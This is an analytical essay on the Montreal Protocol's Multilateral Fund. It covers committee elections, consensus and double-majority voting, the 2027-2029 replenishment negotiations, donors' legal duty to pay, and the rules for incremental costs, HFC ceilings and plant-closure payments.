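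By July there were two nominations for the Eastern European seat, from Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that the meeting started about an hour late while delegates were still negotiating in private, and that the president called the meeting's officers into a huddle at the front of the room. The Bulletin covers UN environmental talks from inside the conference centre.

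The meeting opened at 11.10 a.m. Armenia announced that the group had agreed on Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan's representative said the country had put itself forward to help the group reach consensus and had now withdrawn in a spirit of compromise. The parties elected Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway by acclamation, and the meeting closed at noon.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that only 90 of the 147 parties then present had valid credentials. The officers recommended letting the other 57 take part in the discussions and send their papers later, and even this led to an argument about procedure. If the parties had voted, they might first have had to decide whether those 57 could vote. Consensus lets the parties avoid settling such questions, which gives all of them a reason to prefer it.

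The double-majority rule would not have applied to this vote, because filling an Implementation Committee seat is neither a decision about the Fund nor an adjustment. The rule would have been of little use anyway, because the dispute was within one regional group and did not set donors against recipients.

The election filled the seat but did not resolve the underlying dispute. The Central Asian states had taken part in the Eastern European group for more than three decades, and Kazakhstan wanted the parties to recognise this in a formal decision. Russia, Azerbaijan, the other Central Asian states, China, Iran and several Arab states supported the proposal. The European Union, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States replied that a regional group should settle its own membership by consensus.

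During the week one party suggested that the group could nominate Central Asian states for senior posts if all 23 of its members agreed. Central Asian delegates rejected this because they already regarded themselves as full members and the plan would have let any one of the 23 block their nominations. Czechia, also speaking for five neighbours, called the proposal pragmatic and balanced. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the talks ended without agreement and that the question went onto the agenda for November's Meeting of the Parties.

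Candidates for the Executive Committee also need the support of their own group first. Consensus within a group can act as a second veto, held by a country's neighbours, and equal seats for donors and recipients do nothing to limit it. As in 2026, the 2023 election looked uncertain enough for observers to remark on the lack of a vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) notes that the parties elected members of the governing bodies by acclamation, "avoiding a vote".

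### Bargaining with a vote in reserve

Consensus means only that no member objected at the end. A member may have accepted a decision because it got something in return, because it expected to lose a vote, or because its delegation wanted the meeting to end. The unbroken record of consensus therefore does not show that donors and recipients usually agree.

The unused voting rule probably still affects how long a member can hold out. If one member objects to a proposal, the other thirteen could outvote it, so its objection matters only because they would rather give way or wait than break with custom. Four recipients or four donors objecting together are in a much stronger position, because they could also defeat the proposal in a vote. The rule should therefore encourage members to seek allies within their own group before holding out.

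Consensus can still give a single delegation more influence than its one vote would. During the talks on the Fund's next budget in July 2026, several delegates opposed any further wording on energy efficiency, and one warned against "snatching defeat from the jaws of victory". One delegation insisted on a short proposal anyway, and the others eventually put part of it into the text.

Failed proposals are seldom formally rejected in this system. They tend to be dropped or raised again later. At the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties, for example, the parties could not agree on how to run new atmospheric monitoring stations and adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade and postponed these until 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

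The Executive Committee had made more progress on monitoring that June, when it set aside US$9.25 million for the three pilot projects, according to the Multilateral Fund. A body of fourteen can presumably reach consensus more easily than one of 198. But the Committee also faced a simpler question, because it was deciding on funding for pilots while the full Meeting was arguing about governance, data-sharing and liability.

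### The dispute over HFC money for small consumers

A continuing argument over the Committee's cost guidelines for HFCs, the rules on how much it pays for each country's phase-down, shows how members bargain and what harm delay can do. Countries that use very little of the chemicals think the present funding levels are too low. They still have to train technicians and control imports, and many of these costs are no lower for a country that uses less.

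Their case has expert support. A task force of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel told delegates in July 2026 that fixed costs and training would take up most of the money available to such countries, leaving too little for demonstration projects or for building further skills. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft report, the task force based its main estimates on the Committee's existing funding rules, without guessing at future changes.

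The Committee is due to review the guidelines in 2028, before countries begin the second stage of their HFC plans. In July 2026 Cuba proposed that the parties ask the Committee to build the task force's findings into that review. Cuba argued that there was already too little money for the first stage and that the shortage would be worse in the second. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported the proposal. Mexico agreed with its spirit, which may not amount to support.

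The European Union, Canada and the United States objected to the parties using the task force's report to make requests of the Committee. Canada and the United States added that the group negotiating the budget was already discussing small consumers. These procedural arguments were reasonable, but they also suited the donors, because the decision would stay with the Committee, where any four donors can stop an increase.

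As there was no consensus, the co-chair asked Cuba to talk to the other delegations informally. Cuba was not available to report back when the closing session reached the item on Friday evening. Budget talks had been running alongside the session, which had to finish by 9 p.m., when the interpreters' time ran out. The co-chair closed the item some time after 8.30, without anyone having voted against the proposal, and the meeting ended at 8.39.

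During the budget talks, donors and recipients consulted separately on Friday before returning to the joint negotiation. Some delegates wanted the task force to estimate in detail the extra money that small consumers would need for their fixed costs. Others preferred a shorter request for a high-end funding scenario, and the group settled on that. Small consumers thus gained another figure in an expert report, but no instruction to the Committee. They probably could not have got much more without a concession from the donors, since neither side could impose its wording.

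Cuba could still take the matter to the Committee directly. One delegation, evidently Cuba's, said it had already prepared a document for the Committee's hundredth meeting, due in June 2027. Cuba has been on the Committee for the past three years, though it must win its seat again each year. Lesotho, another supporter, held the chair in 2026, but a donor takes over in 2027.

Delay may be the bigger problem. The ninety-eighth meeting was in June 2026 and the hundredth is a year later, so the Committee now meets about twice a year. Under its rules, unfinished items go onto the next meeting's agenda unless members decide otherwise, so each failure to agree delays a decision by about six months.

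Most recipient states must cut their permitted HFC consumption by 10 per cent in 2029. If the Committee opened its review in mid-2028 and needed three meetings to finish it, the new guidelines would arrive in mid-2029, after the cut had taken effect. Second-stage plans would then either wait for the new rules or go ahead under the old ones. This would hurt small consumers most, because they consider the old rules inadequate. Equal votes allow recipients to block a reduction in these funding levels, but not to raise them or make the donors hurry.

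Delay can hurt donors too. They want recipient states to use less of these chemicals, and a recipient that lacks money may have an excuse under Article 5 for missing its limits. But donors would usually find waiting easier, because their money stays in the Fund while the recipients' legal deadlines approach.

The Fund's plan approvals offer some evidence of slow progress. By October 2026 the Committee had approved first-stage HFC plans worth US$174.5 million for 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Most recipient states had been under an HFC freeze since 2024. But some countries without a plan had not ratified the HFC amendment, and others had later deadlines or did not want money.

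EIA reports that in 2025 American negotiators repeatedly said the last budget had been too high and the Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. Long disputes over guidelines could produce such a surplus, but so could an oversized budget, which was the Americans' explanation. The pandemic had also already left a large unspent balance from the previous three years. The whole surplus should therefore not be attributed to decisions by consensus.

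## Who decides how much money there is

The Executive Committee can spend only the money the Fund has. All the parties together set that amount every three years, in a budget decision called a replenishment. The double-majority rule applies there too, so recipients can veto the budget. The veto is of little use to them, because if the parties reach no agreement, donors keep their money and recipients must still meet their deadlines.

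The parties took a year to negotiate the budget for 2027 to 2029. They spent much of that time arguing over an estimate of how much money recipient states would need, and then agreed on a budget of roughly half that amount.

### The panel's instructions and its first estimate

The round began in Nairobi in November 2025, when the parties wrote terms of reference for the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. They asked what recipient states would need in order to comply with their limits, and wanted an answer "informed by, but independent of" the Fund's business plan. For factory conversions, the panel had to consider the cost of past projects as well as the maximum rates per kilogram in the Executive Committee's guidelines.

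The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) estimates that ending HCFC use would require US$549 million in 2027 to 2029 at the guideline rates, but only US$428 million at past costs. Recipients have some control over the guideline rates because they can block changes to them in the Committee. By asking for past costs to be used as well, the parties reduced the effect of those rates on the estimate.

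A task force of 18 experts, 12 of them from recipient states, did the calculations. It published its first estimate in May 2026.

| Purpose, 2027 to 2029 | Low estimate (US$ million) | High estimate (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Cutting HFCs | 702 | 1,053 |
| National ozone offices, agencies and the Fund's own costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

Most of the range for HFCs comes from timing. The Fund would spend at least US$970 million on them in these three years on a fast schedule, and at least US$702 million on a slow one. But the slow schedule has higher spending later, and both add up to between US$2.3 billion and US$2.5 billion by 2035, so a donor that preferred the slow schedule was asking to delay its payments rather than reduce them.

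Some of the task force's assumptions raised the estimate. It assumed that all 19 recipient states still outside the HFC amendment would ratify it by 2029, which the panel later admitted was optimistic. It also measured cuts from each country's baseline, although many countries use less than their baseline allows. Other choices lowered the estimate. The task force took 15 per cent off the cost of factory conversions, because the Fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a company, and it left out the cost of project management units. The task force estimated that reversing both choices could add about 15 per cent to the total.

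### A week of bargaining in Bangkok

The parties discussed the estimate in Bangkok in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records a fairly clear split between donors and recipients. The United States complained that the task force was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed, and New Zealand regretted the large sum left over. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the needs the panel had identified.

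The parties then set up a contact group, an informal negotiating group open to any of them, with co-chairs from the Netherlands and the Maldives. It met every day that week. Delegates first questioned the panel about its methods, then negotiated a list of changes for a second report.

One of the main disputes was whether to measure cuts from a country's baseline or from its actual consumption. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes of HFCs but uses only 70. Its limit in 2029 will be 90 tonnes, so it is already 20 tonnes under. The estimate still includes money for a 10-tonne cut, because it measures from the baseline. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to use actual consumption, but several parties opposed this. Their best argument is probably that demand for cooling is growing quickly, so a country that is under its limit today may not stay there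 without help.

The group reached a compromise on Friday. The panel would take account of costs and average funding levels over the past six years, which was likely to suit donors. It would also add a high-end figure for a possible new budget line to collect and destroy used refrigerants, which could only help recipients.

These changes made little difference to the panel's estimate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports a later range of US$1.230 billion to US$1.692 billion, about 4 per cent lower at each end.

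### US$695 million

The final talks took place in Kigali in November 2026. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked delegates for an ambitious budget and told them to begin with resources, "because everything else depends on them". Negotiations ran into the early hours of Saturday, a day after the meeting was due to end. The parties settled on US$695 million, made up of US$360 million in new contributions and US$335 million carried over from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

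The previous round, in 2023, had ended very differently. *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that the panel's last estimate that year was US$1.141 billion. The parties agreed on US$965 million, within 1 per cent of the low estimate the panel had published that May.

| | 2024 to 2026 | 2027 to 2029 |
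|---|---|---|
| Panel's last estimate | US$1,141 million | US$1,230 million to US$1,692 million |
| Total budget | US$965 million | US$695 million |
| New contributions | US$526 million | US$360 million |
| Total as a share of the estimate | 85 per cent | 41 to 57 per cent |
| New contributions as a share of the estimate | 46 per cent | 21 to 29 per cent |

The 2026 total of US$695 million is the second largest in the Fund's history, but new contributions are the smallest since regular replenishments began in 1994. Every earlier round raised between US$400 million and US$526 million in new contributions. The fall is much steeper after inflation. Dreyfus and colleagues calculated that the US$455 million raised for 1994 to 1996 was worth about US$938 million in 2023 dollars, and donors have now agreed to less than two-fifths of that.

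The last two headline budgets add up to US$1.66 billion, but donors agreed to only US$886 million of new contributions across the two. Most of the rest came from earlier periods, and some of the same money may have appeared in both budgets.

### Was the estimate too high or the budget too low?

EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates in Kigali, whom it does not identify, said the sum did not reflect real and growing needs. Recipients had made a similar argument in July, but the Ozone Secretariat called the support "adequate".

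Donors had good evidence that the previous budget was too big, because the Fund carried over US$335 million, or 35 per cent of it. This suggests that the Fund used or committed about US$630 million in three years, so US$695 million is a modest increase on that.

A surplus does not show that recipients needed less, however. Part of the money carried into the 2024 budget dated from 2018 to 2020. Dreyfus and colleagues attribute this older surplus of US$246 million to pandemic delays and a revised agreement with China, whose funding the Committee had cut after scientists detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. Neither cause made it any cheaper to train technicians or convert factories elsewhere. (Gabrielle Dreyfus, who argued for a large budget in 2023, also served on the 2026 task force.)

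In the panel's May estimate, ending HCFCs and covering running costs would take between US$580 million and US$702 million. That would leave at most US$115 million of the new budget for HFCs, which the panel estimated would need at least US$702 million. Either the panel's figures are much too high or a lot of work on HFCs will have to wait until after 2029.

Both are probably partly true. Using baselines and assuming that every recipient would ratify seem to have inflated the estimate. But none of the panel's main scenarios came close to US$695 million, so the final figure looks more like the result of bargaining than a correction of the estimate. Postponed work would also add to the need for 2030 to 2032, which the panel already puts at US$1.1 billion to US$1.3 billion.

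Slow decisions in the Executive Committee may have added to the surplus that donors pointed to. A recipient may be right to block a bad rule there, but the delay can help reduce the next budget.

### Why recipients cannot vote themselves more money

Recipient states could have rejected the US$695 million, but they would then have had only the US$335 million already in the system until the parties agreed on new contributions. When four recipients block a new rule in the Executive Committee, the old rule stays in force, but blocking a replenishment doesn't preserve the old budget, which runs out at the end of the third year.

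The double-majority rule protects donors as a group but not the largest contributors. The recipients could not have forced through a larger sum on their own, because any budget needs a majority of the donors voting. But each donor has one vote regardless of how much it contributes, so in theory all the recipients and 26 small donors could adopt a budget that the United States, Japan and Germany opposed.

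In practice the largest payers hardly need the protection, because the other parties have no way to collect the money. A government that lost such a vote could pay late, or pay only what its parliament approved. A budget passed without the largest donors' consent would be worth little, so the parties have a strong reason to settle it by consensus, even when the talks run long.

### Sharing the bill

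Once the parties agree on the total, a formula based on the United Nations scale of assessments determines what each donor owes. Recipient states pay into the UN's budget but owe nothing to the Fund, so the formula raises the donors' percentages in proportion until they add up to 100. For example, if donors together paid 70 per cent of UN dues, a donor that paid 7 per cent of those dues would owe 10 per cent of the Fund's new money.

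No donor has to pay more than 22 per cent of total contributions, and the other donors cover the difference. This cap mainly benefits the United States, the largest contributor to the UN's budget. A donor at the cap owes about US$79 million for 2027 to 2029, or US$26 million a year. If the parties had adopted the panel's estimate and used the same carry-over, it would have owed between US$197 million and US$299 million for the three years.

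Donors can pay in cash or with promissory notes, written promises that the Fund can cash later. Many can also pay in their own currency. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026), a set of templates for the Kigali meeting, would let donors with fairly stable inflation use the average exchange rate from the first half of 2026 for all three years. If a donor's currency then lost 10 per cent of its value against the dollar, the Fund would receive 10 per cent fewer dollars from that donor than budgeted. It would receive more than budgeted if the currency rose.

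Some of the US$335 million carried over may be money that donors still owe. The Ozone Secretariat's template describes this part of the budget as "anticipated contributions" due for the previous three years, together with money from other sources.

### Late and missing payments

Late payment nearly caused a crisis in the Fund's early years. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, a law journal article (Duval, 1999), reports that donors had pledged US$393 million for 1991 to 1994, but the Fund had received only US$216 million of it by October 1994. India threatened to leave the treaty unless donors honoured their commitments. The Fund had also paid out just US$25 million of the money it had received. Officials blamed late contributions and administrative problems in approving projects.

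Payment then improved, and for 1991 to 1995 as a whole donors paid about 88 per cent of what they owed. Their longer record is better. They had contributed US$4.4 billion by May 2023, according to Dreyfus and colleagues, while the replenishments had called for about US$4.5 billion up to the end of 2022. This suggests arrears at that point of US$100 million or more, or a few per cent of the total, but the estimate is rough because both figures are rounded and the payments include some for 2023. The amount owed will have changed since then. The Fund's treasurer reports on contributions to each meeting of the Executive Committee.

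Even small arrears can hurt recipients, because the Committee can approve a three-year spending plan and still have to wait for the cash.

### Is non-payment a breach of the treaty?

The United States has argued that contributions are not a legal obligation. Duval disagrees and sees an "extremely strong argument" that a donor breaches the London Amendment if it fails to contribute. The text of Article 10 supports this view well, because it uses "shall", the normal treaty word for a duty. Contributions from donor states "shall" finance the Fund, on the basis of the UN scale, and the Fund "shall" meet agreed incremental costs.

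The same article uses weaker language for other parties, meaning recipient states, which it only encourages to contribute. That distinction would make little sense if donors' payments were voluntary too. The European Union cited Article 10 in Bangkok in July 2026, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarises the article as encouraging donors to contribute. The summary may be loose, and the EU may have been hinting that richer recipients should pay. If the EU did mean donors, its reading of the text strongly favoured itself.

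There is a reasonable case on the other side. Article 10 names no sum and no deadline. The Meeting of the Parties sets each country's contribution by decision, and such decisions do not usually bind states as a treaty does. The draft for 2026 only "urges" donors to pay in full and as early as possible, and contains no penalty for those that don't.

On the most convincing reading, donors have a legal duty to finance the Fund, but the exact amount each owes is less clearly binding. A donor that paid nothing for years would be hard to defend, but one that paid 90 per cent of its share, or paid a year late, could argue that it was still meeting its duty.

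The treaty sets no minimum on what donors must agree to pay. They must meet all "agreed" incremental costs, and they can veto the total. Donors therefore broke no promise when the parties settled on US$360 million of new money, even if the panel's estimate was right. The legal dispute matters only for money that donors have already agreed to pay.

Recipients would also gain little from winning the legal argument. Under general treaty law, a serious breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty in whole or in part. Recipients that did this would free themselves from their limits, but would weaken their claim to the money and damage the ozone layer that protects them.

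### Bargaining without votes

Recipients have asked for more money most effectively by warning that they could not comply without it. India made this threat bluntly in 1994, and China gave a milder warning in 1996. China's government estimated that replacing CFCs in refrigerator production would cost US$260 million and said it could not meet its commitments without more money and technology. Meanwhile, its state planners were aiming for a 30 per cent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. Donors had to take both countries seriously, as they had in 1990.

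Such a warning would have been less convincing in 2026. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and recipient states' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023, according to an October 2026 briefing by the Ozone Secretariat. Many recipients are also well below their limits. Recipient states had the same votes as in 1994 but could not credibly claim that they were about to miss their targets, which may be one reason they had to accept so much less than the panel's estimate.

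## What the Fund pays for

Once the parties have settled the Fund's budget, how much a country or factory gets depends on what counts as an "agreed incremental cost". Article 10 does not define the phrase, and donor and recipient states have been working out a definition since 1990.

*The Multilateral Fund* (Reed, 2011), a set of slides from the Fund Secretariat, defines "incremental" cost as the difference between the status quo and the world's environmental objective. For a refrigerator factory, this is the cost of making refrigerators without the controlled chemical, minus the cost of carrying on as before. If the company would have bought a new machine anyway, the price of that machine is not incremental. "Agreed" means that a cost counts only if it fits rules that donors and recipients have both accepted, and most of the arguments have been about this condition.

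### The list of costs

The parties adopted a list of eligible costs in London in 1990 and a second version in Copenhagen in 1992. The list is "indicative", so other costs can qualify. UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* gives the 1992 text, which covers the costs of making substitutes, using them in factories, and replacing or servicing equipment that people already own. Companies can claim for patents, machinery, retraining, research and raw materials, and for plants that have to close early.

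The list of cost categories favours recipients, since it includes most of what a company could reasonably claim. But it gives no amounts and leaves most of the expensive questions to the Executive Committee. Recurring costs count only for "a transition period to be defined". The Committee can set cut-off dates for closed plants and decides whether to accept unlisted costs. Projects must use the most cost-effective option, but they must also take account of the country's industrial strategy and try to avoid deindustrialisation and lost exports. Donors and recipients could both cite that principle in their favour, and it was already in the 1990 version, UNEP's *Annex IV*.

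The Committee later applied these principles mainly through cost-effectiveness thresholds, which cap what the Fund will pay for each kilogram of a chemical that a factory stops using. The parties asked for HFC rules within two years of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, but the Committee did not agree on most of them until December 2024. The table gives the main ceilings from UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), with the part of each that can normally go towards operating costs.

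| Factory's product | Ceiling (US$ per kg of HFCs) | Limit for operating costs (US$ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Home air conditioners | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |

Small firms can get more because some of their costs do not shrink with the size of the factory. The ceiling is 32 per cent higher for refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes of HFCs or less, and 40 per cent higher for foam makers that use 20 tonnes or less.

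### A refrigerator factory

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 household refrigerators a year and puts 200 grams of HFC-134a into each, or 20 tonnes a year. It wants to switch to isobutane, which is flammable. A company from a donor state owns a quarter of the business. All the figures in this example are invented except the ceiling of US$13.76.

| Step | Calculation | US$ |
|---|---|---|
| Charging machines, gas detectors, ventilation and training | | 300,000 |
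| Subtract the cost of a machine due for replacement anyway | | −60,000 |
| Add a year of safer electrical parts | 100,000 × US$2.00 | +200,000 |
| Subtract a year of savings on refrigerant | 100,000 × US$0.90 | −90,000 |
| Incremental cost | | 350,000 |
| Apply the ceiling | 20,000 kg × US$13.76 | 275,200 |
| Subtract the foreign-owned quarter | 275,200 × 25 per cent | −68,800 |
| Grant | | 206,400 |

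The net operating cost is US$110,000, or US$5.50 per kilogram, which is within the limit of US$5.75. But the total cost of US$17.50 per kilogram is above the overall ceiling, so the company must pay the remaining US$143,600 itself. It must also pay the extra operating costs after the first year, unless the safer parts get cheaper.

The company would get US$56,100 more if the Fund subtracted the foreign-owned quarter from the full cost before applying the ceiling, because the remaining US$262,500 would be below the ceiling.

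Induglob's grant, which the Committee approved before it had set ceilings for HFCs, came to about US$25.70 per kilogram. Under the current rules, a small commercial refrigeration firm can normally get up to US$21.78 per kilogram. At that rate Induglob would have received about US$227,000 instead of US$267,885, and less still at the rate for household refrigerators. The ceilings are therefore low enough to reduce some grants, though early projects may have cost more because companies and agencies were still learning.

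### Savings, operating costs and loans

A new production line can save a company money, for example by using less refrigerant or wasting fewer parts. The more of these savings the Committee subtracts, the less donors pay. Under the 1992 list, the Committee must consider savings "on a case-by-case basis", a compromise that postponed the dispute until a specific factory came up for funding.

Two recipients, India and Malaysia, proposed an amendment to the list in 1994, and the parties sent it to a working group, according to UNEP's *Decision VI/18*. The Ozone Secretariat still publishes the 1992 text as the list, so the proposal probably did not change it.

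Donors did better on operating costs. Recipients had established that these costs were eligible, but the Fund pays them for only a limited period, and a factory may face them for many years. The HFC rules also cap the payment per kilogram. Recipients won an exception for small firms that can show a climate-friendly alternative is not feasible within that cap. The Committee can then approve more for operating costs, as long as the whole grant stays under its own ceiling.

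In theory, a conversion should leave a company no richer or poorer, which Kelly describes as an assumption built into the method. This is hard to achieve in practice. Tieszen's master's report, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (2010), finds that companies profited from the projects they took part in. Some of the profits may have come from savings that the Committee failed to subtract, and some from better products made with newer machinery.

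Recipients won the argument over loans. Article 10 allows the Fund to give grants or cheap loans, and donors had good reason to want some of their money back. A 1995 action plan provided for loans by the end of 1996 if there was demand. The United States presented a paper on lending in 1999, and Canada suggested safeguards, such as not requiring recipient governments to take on extra debt. According to Kelly, a debate in April 2003 only hardened the division between donors and recipients. Grants were already the normal practice, so recipients could keep them by not agreeing to a change.

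The Committee has since made a small exception, setting aside US$40 million for two projects that will lend money to buyers of energy-efficient equipment. National financial institutions must repay the loans in full, and the money goes back to the Multilateral Fund after eight years. This is better for donors than Canada's 1999 proposal to spend any repaid money in the same country.

### Foreign owners and new factories

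Donors also gained from the rule on foreign ownership. When owners from donor states hold part of a company, the Fund does not pay that share of the project's cost. Donors did not want to pay multinationals based in their own countries to convert factories abroad, since those companies could often afford the work and might already own the technology.

Chemicals used in a foreign-owned factory still count towards the recipient country's limit, so its government has to make the owner pay for conversion or find larger cuts elsewhere. A change of owner can also end a company's chance of a grant. In 1999 the Committee decided that nobody could reapply for a project it had cancelled because the company had passed to owners from a donor state (UNEP, *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties*, 1999).

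The 2024 rules are stricter in one respect. A company that is even partly owned by a multinational cannot get the higher rates for small firms, even if the multinational comes from a recipient state. This restriction seems sensible where a parent company can pay, but it treats a 5 per cent stake the same as full ownership.

Without a cut-off date, a company could build a factory that used HFCs and expect the Fund to pay for converting it later. The Fund therefore does not pay to convert production capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in most recipient states, or after 1 January 2024 in the later group, which includes India.

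Donors needed this protection, but the dates are generous. Companies had more than three years after the Kigali Amendment to build factories that would still be eligible for funding, and companies in India had more than seven. Each date also starts the three-year period that determines the country's baseline. A factory that opened in Brazil in 2021 could therefore raise Brazil's limit on HFCs, even though the Fund would not pay to convert it.

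Recipients gained more from the rule on repeat conversions. Many companies had replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, sometimes with the Fund's money, and then found that the treaty restricted HFCs too. The Committee agreed to treat these companies like those converting for the first time, although donors could have refused to pay again. A company that then moves to a less harmful HFC because nothing better is available may qualify for another grant, if its country needs the conversion to meet the last HFC limit. One factory could in principle receive three grants this way. The company would have been following the treaty each time, though the repeated funding sounds wasteful.

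### Patents and the choice of technology

Recipient states had asked for technology as well as money, but they mainly got money to buy the technology. The list of eligible costs includes patents, designs and any increase in royalties. Under the HFC rules, the Fund covers these costs for manufacturers when they are "necessary and cost-effective". The Fund cannot make a patent owner sell a licence, even when it can pay the owner's price.

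The parties tried to go further in 1996 by setting up an informal group to advise on removing obstacles to technology transfer. Two years later, the group had held long discussions without reaching full agreement (UNEP, *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties*, 1998).

Some of the Fund's spending on technology probably benefited companies in donor states. Kelly reports that chemical companies in developed countries did most of the research on substitutes. Greenpeace criticised the World Bank's technical advisers because some had close ties to those companies. An adviser with such ties might have favoured a patented chemical over an ordinary hydrocarbon, although the criticism does not prove that the advice was bad.

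Recipients have more control over which technology they use. The HFC rules let each country choose technologies and decide which chemicals and industries to tackle first. The ceilings limit this freedom, since a company that picks an expensive option must pay whatever the Fund does not cover. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, recommended tracking the patents on important substitutes and their expiry dates. A country could use that information to save a lot of money if it could convert its factories a little later without exceeding its HFC limits.

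### Paying chemical plants to close

Converting refrigerator factories reduces demand for CFCs but does not close the plants that make them. The 1992 list allowed payment for plants that had to close early but gave no method for calculating it. The Committee asked a subgroup with equal numbers of donors and recipients to devise one. In 1998 the donor members were Canada, Italy and the United States, and the recipient members were China, Costa Rica and India. China and India were therefore helping to write the rules for payments that would mostly go to them.

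In March 1999 the Committee approved an agreement to pay China US$150 million over ten years for closing all its CFC production. That November it approved one to pay India US$82 million over ten years for closing its CFC production and eventually its HCFC production. The first payments were made that same year: US$21.8 million to China and almost US$13 million to India.

These agreements cost the Fund less per kilogram than the refrigeration projects it approved in 1999. According to Kelly, the agreements would end production of 45,000 tonnes in China and over 22,000 tonnes in India, so the Fund paid about US$3.30 per kilogram in China and US$3.70 in India, compared with about US$12 for the refrigeration projects. But the Fund usually had to pay both to close a plant and to convert the factories that had bought its CFCs.

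Both donors and recipients gained. China and India received large sums for industries that the treaty would have made them close by 2010 anyway. Donors got a fixed price and a steadily shrinking supply of CFCs, which also put pressure on buyers in other countries. An official in Mongolia, which bought its CFCs from Russia and China, expected imports to stop and planned to prepare local importers.

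In 2013 the Committee reached a larger agreement with China to end HCFC production by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the sum as up to US$380 million, while ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) gives US$385 million. China also agreed to retire idle plants, which stops their owners from restarting them if prices rise, though it does not reduce current production.

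China's share of the money shows how much these large agreements mattered. China had received US$851 million by July 2009, a third of everything the Fund had paid out, according to figures that Tieszen cites. It also accounted for about 59 per cent of the tonnes due for phase-out in the countries that had received more than US$10 million, so the Fund paid it a fairly low price per tonne.

The Committee has not yet decided how much it will pay for closing HFC plants. Lost profits, compensation for workers and the cost of dismantling the plant are all eligible. The subgroup will consider compensation case by case once countries have officially reported their production. The outcome again matters a great deal to China and India, and to the donors that would have to pay.

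### Countries that use very little

Per-kilogram ceilings do not work for a country with no refrigerator factories and a few hundred repair workshops. The HFC rules therefore give fixed sums to countries that used 360 tonnes or less a year to service equipment. Each sum covers all the work needed for the 10 per cent cut due in 2029.

| HFCs used in servicing (tonnes a year) | Funding (US$) |
|---|---|
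| Under 15 | 135,000 |
| 40 to 80 | 158,000 |
| 160 to 200 | 190,000 |
| 300 to 360 | 360,000 |

A country can get 20 per cent more funding if it commits to cutting 10 per cent from its actual use in the baseline years. This is usually harder than cutting 10 per cent from the official baseline, which also includes an allowance based on HCFCs.

Small countries get far more per kilogram under these rules. A country that uses 10 tonnes and cuts one would get US$135,000, or US$135 per kilogram, while larger countries get at most US$5.10 per kilogram for servicing. At that rate, a country that had to cut 50 tonnes would receive US$255,000. Some smaller countries can get US$360,000, so the rules let the larger country claim up to that amount instead.

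But US$135,000 is not much for several years of training technicians and customs officers. The Fund allows up to US$30,000, more than a fifth of that amount, just for an independent check of a small country's HFC figures. Small countries therefore want higher fixed sums when the Committee reviews the rules in 2028.

Donors and recipients are less clearly opposed on small countries' costs than on foreign ownership. The parties have already fixed the Fund's budget, so extra money for Grenada might come out of what is available for India or Brazil. The recipients' seven votes protect them as a group but do not guarantee small countries a share.

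Small countries gained more when the Committee began to pay for the offices that recipient states needed to collect data and run their phase-outs. The original list had no category for this cost. According to Kelly, many donors questioned the expense because they wanted to pay for quick cuts in chemicals, not general development. By November 1999 the Committee had nevertheless approved US$25 million for offices in 104 countries, and in 2001 it raised the funding rate by 30 per cent. Many offices in Africa and Latin America still had at most two permanent staff.

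### From single projects to national plans

In the 1990s the Fund mostly paid for one factory at a time. Agencies began with large companies because they were easy to find and used a lot of chemicals. This left thousands of small workshops without grants, and a grant to one company did not prevent its competitor from using more of the chemicals. Kelly concludes that the approach did little to persuade governments to reduce national consumption.

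An early alternative was China's plan for phasing out halons. In November 1997 the Committee approved US$62 million in principle for the whole industry. It released US$12.4 million for 1998 and US$9.7 million in the next instalment, and further money depended on progress. The CFC production agreements used a similar arrangement. In 2001 the Committee adopted a strategy that encouraged national and industry-wide plans everywhere.

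These plans let recipient governments move money between companies and training without asking the Committee to approve each change, and reach firms that were too small for a separate project. The current rules still allow such group projects. A firm that uses less than 1.5 tonnes of HFCs can get up to two and a half times the normal ceiling, as long as the group's average stays below a lower limit.

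In return, governments took on more financial risk. They normally receive a fixed sum for a fixed reduction and must pay any extra cost themselves. Under the HFC rules, a plan must include a commitment to reach the 10 per cent cut "without further requests for funding". Similarly, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel says that a country that has agreed to phase out HCFCs completely can ask to change its targets after 2030 but should not expect more money.

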